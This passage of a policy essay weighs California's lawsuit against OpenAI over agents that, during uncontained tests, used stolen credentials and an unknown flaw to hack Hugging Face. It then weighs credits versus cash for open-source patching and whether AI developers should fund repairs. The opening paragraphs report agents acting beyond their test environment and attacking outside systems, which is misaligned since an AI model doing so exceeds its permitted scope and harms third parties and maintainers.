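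California's argument about cost is close to Calabresi's. It argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI could isolate one test environment; otherwise, everyone on the internet would have to prepare for its agents. Hugging Face could have prevented some of the harm too. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials as well as an unknown flaw. But no owner can patch an unknown flaw, so OpenAI was still better placed to prevent the attack.

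OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. This reply gives a fair reason to want industry-wide rules, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions in its own tests.

The financial penalty may be the least important part of the case. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money, give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

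A win for California would give developers a strong reason to contain their tests. It wouldn't by itself decide how much a public model must refuse, or require OpenAI to pay maintainers to fix flaws its customers find.

### Credits and wages

AI companies already contribute to defence, mostly in credits for using their own models.

| Who and when | Amount | Form | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
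| OpenAI, February 2026 | $10 million | Credits | Teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, at Glasswing's launch | Up to $100 million | Credits | Use of Mythos Preview by members, at first mainly to find flaws |
| Anthropic, through Glasswing | $4 million | Donations | Open-source security organisations |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $35 million | Credits | Patching open-source software, automating scans and patches, and preventing whole classes of attack |

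Less than 3% of this money is cash. Anthropic describes the $35 million fund as help for people who repair software, and OpenAI wants applicants with a record of fixing flaws as well as finding them. Credits can pay for a model to write patches, test them and sort reports, but a maintainer can't use them to pay rent or hire a person to review the model's work. Credits also cost the donor company less than their face value, because it is supplying its own service.

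Credits cover very little of the cost of a patch. In the 1Password group's study of AI-written patches, each attempt cost about $1.75, whether or not the patch was clean. If a reviewer earns $75 an hour and needs two hours to check each attempt, the review costs $150, more than 80 times as much as writing the patch. A project with credits but no reviewers would collect untested patches.

Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026, on top of roughly 3,000 of its own technical staff, to fix flaws that Mythos and other models had found. If each contractor cost $150,000 a year, an invented figure, the bank would spend $150 million a year on them, slightly more than all the credits in the table. At that rate, Anthropic's $4 million in donations would pay for about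 27 contractors for a year.

The cost of Bank of America's patching is uncertain. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the patching added hundreds of millions of dollars to the bank's third-quarter expenses. But CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) reports that the bank's figure of more than $200 million also includes work on money-laundering controls, and that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, didn't separate the two. He expects the cost to fall because the contractors are there to help with the initial rush.

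The bank can at least pay for its own protection, but many of the programs it depends on probably contain open-source code whose maintainers can't hire even one reviewer.

### Should AI developers pay for repairs?

A government could require any developer that releases a flaw-finding model to help fund repairs. The developer earns money when customers use the model to search code, while the maintainers who receive the reports do much of the resulting work unpaid. A charge would give the developer a reason to reduce that work, for example by filtering out more duplicates and false alarms before customers send them.

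The charge needn't be large. If handling a report takes ten hours at $75 an hour, again an invented figure, Anthropic's 5,087 open-source reports have cost maintainers about $3.8 million, roughly what the company has donated. But those reports are only a small part of the total. At the same rate, handling the 100,000 flaws disclosed this year would cost $75 million, and difficult repairs take far longer than ten hours.

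The main objection to making AI developers pay for repairs is that they didn't write the flaws. A software company that sold careless code would have someone else pay to fix it, and so would have less reason to be careful next time. A charge on finding flaws could also lead AI developers to restrict searches by honest users, leaving more flaws for attackers to exploit. A fund that pays only for repairs to volunteer-run projects would avoid subsidising careless vendors. Charging for access to the model, instead of for each flaw reported, would not penalise people for reporting what they find.

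Developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. They may earn nothing when someone runs a downloaded copy, and they can't see how many flaws it finds. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European government might struggle to collect money from them. A government could still charge for hosted versions, but a high charge on hosted models would push some users towards downloaded ones, which have weaker safeguards. A 1% charge would probably cause few customers to switch, but a 30% charge might cause many to.

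The argument for charging AI developers is strongest for the sudden increase in repair work. Programmers would eventually have had to fix many of these flaws, but because of new models, they have had to do years of this work in months. AI developers chose when to release those models, so it is fair to ask them to pay for extra reviewers, in cash rather than credits, while the backlog lasts. The companies that build products from open-source code should pay for its ordinary maintenance, because they benefit from the repairs whichever model finds the flaws. They should pay even if an open-weight developer doesn't contribute to the fund.
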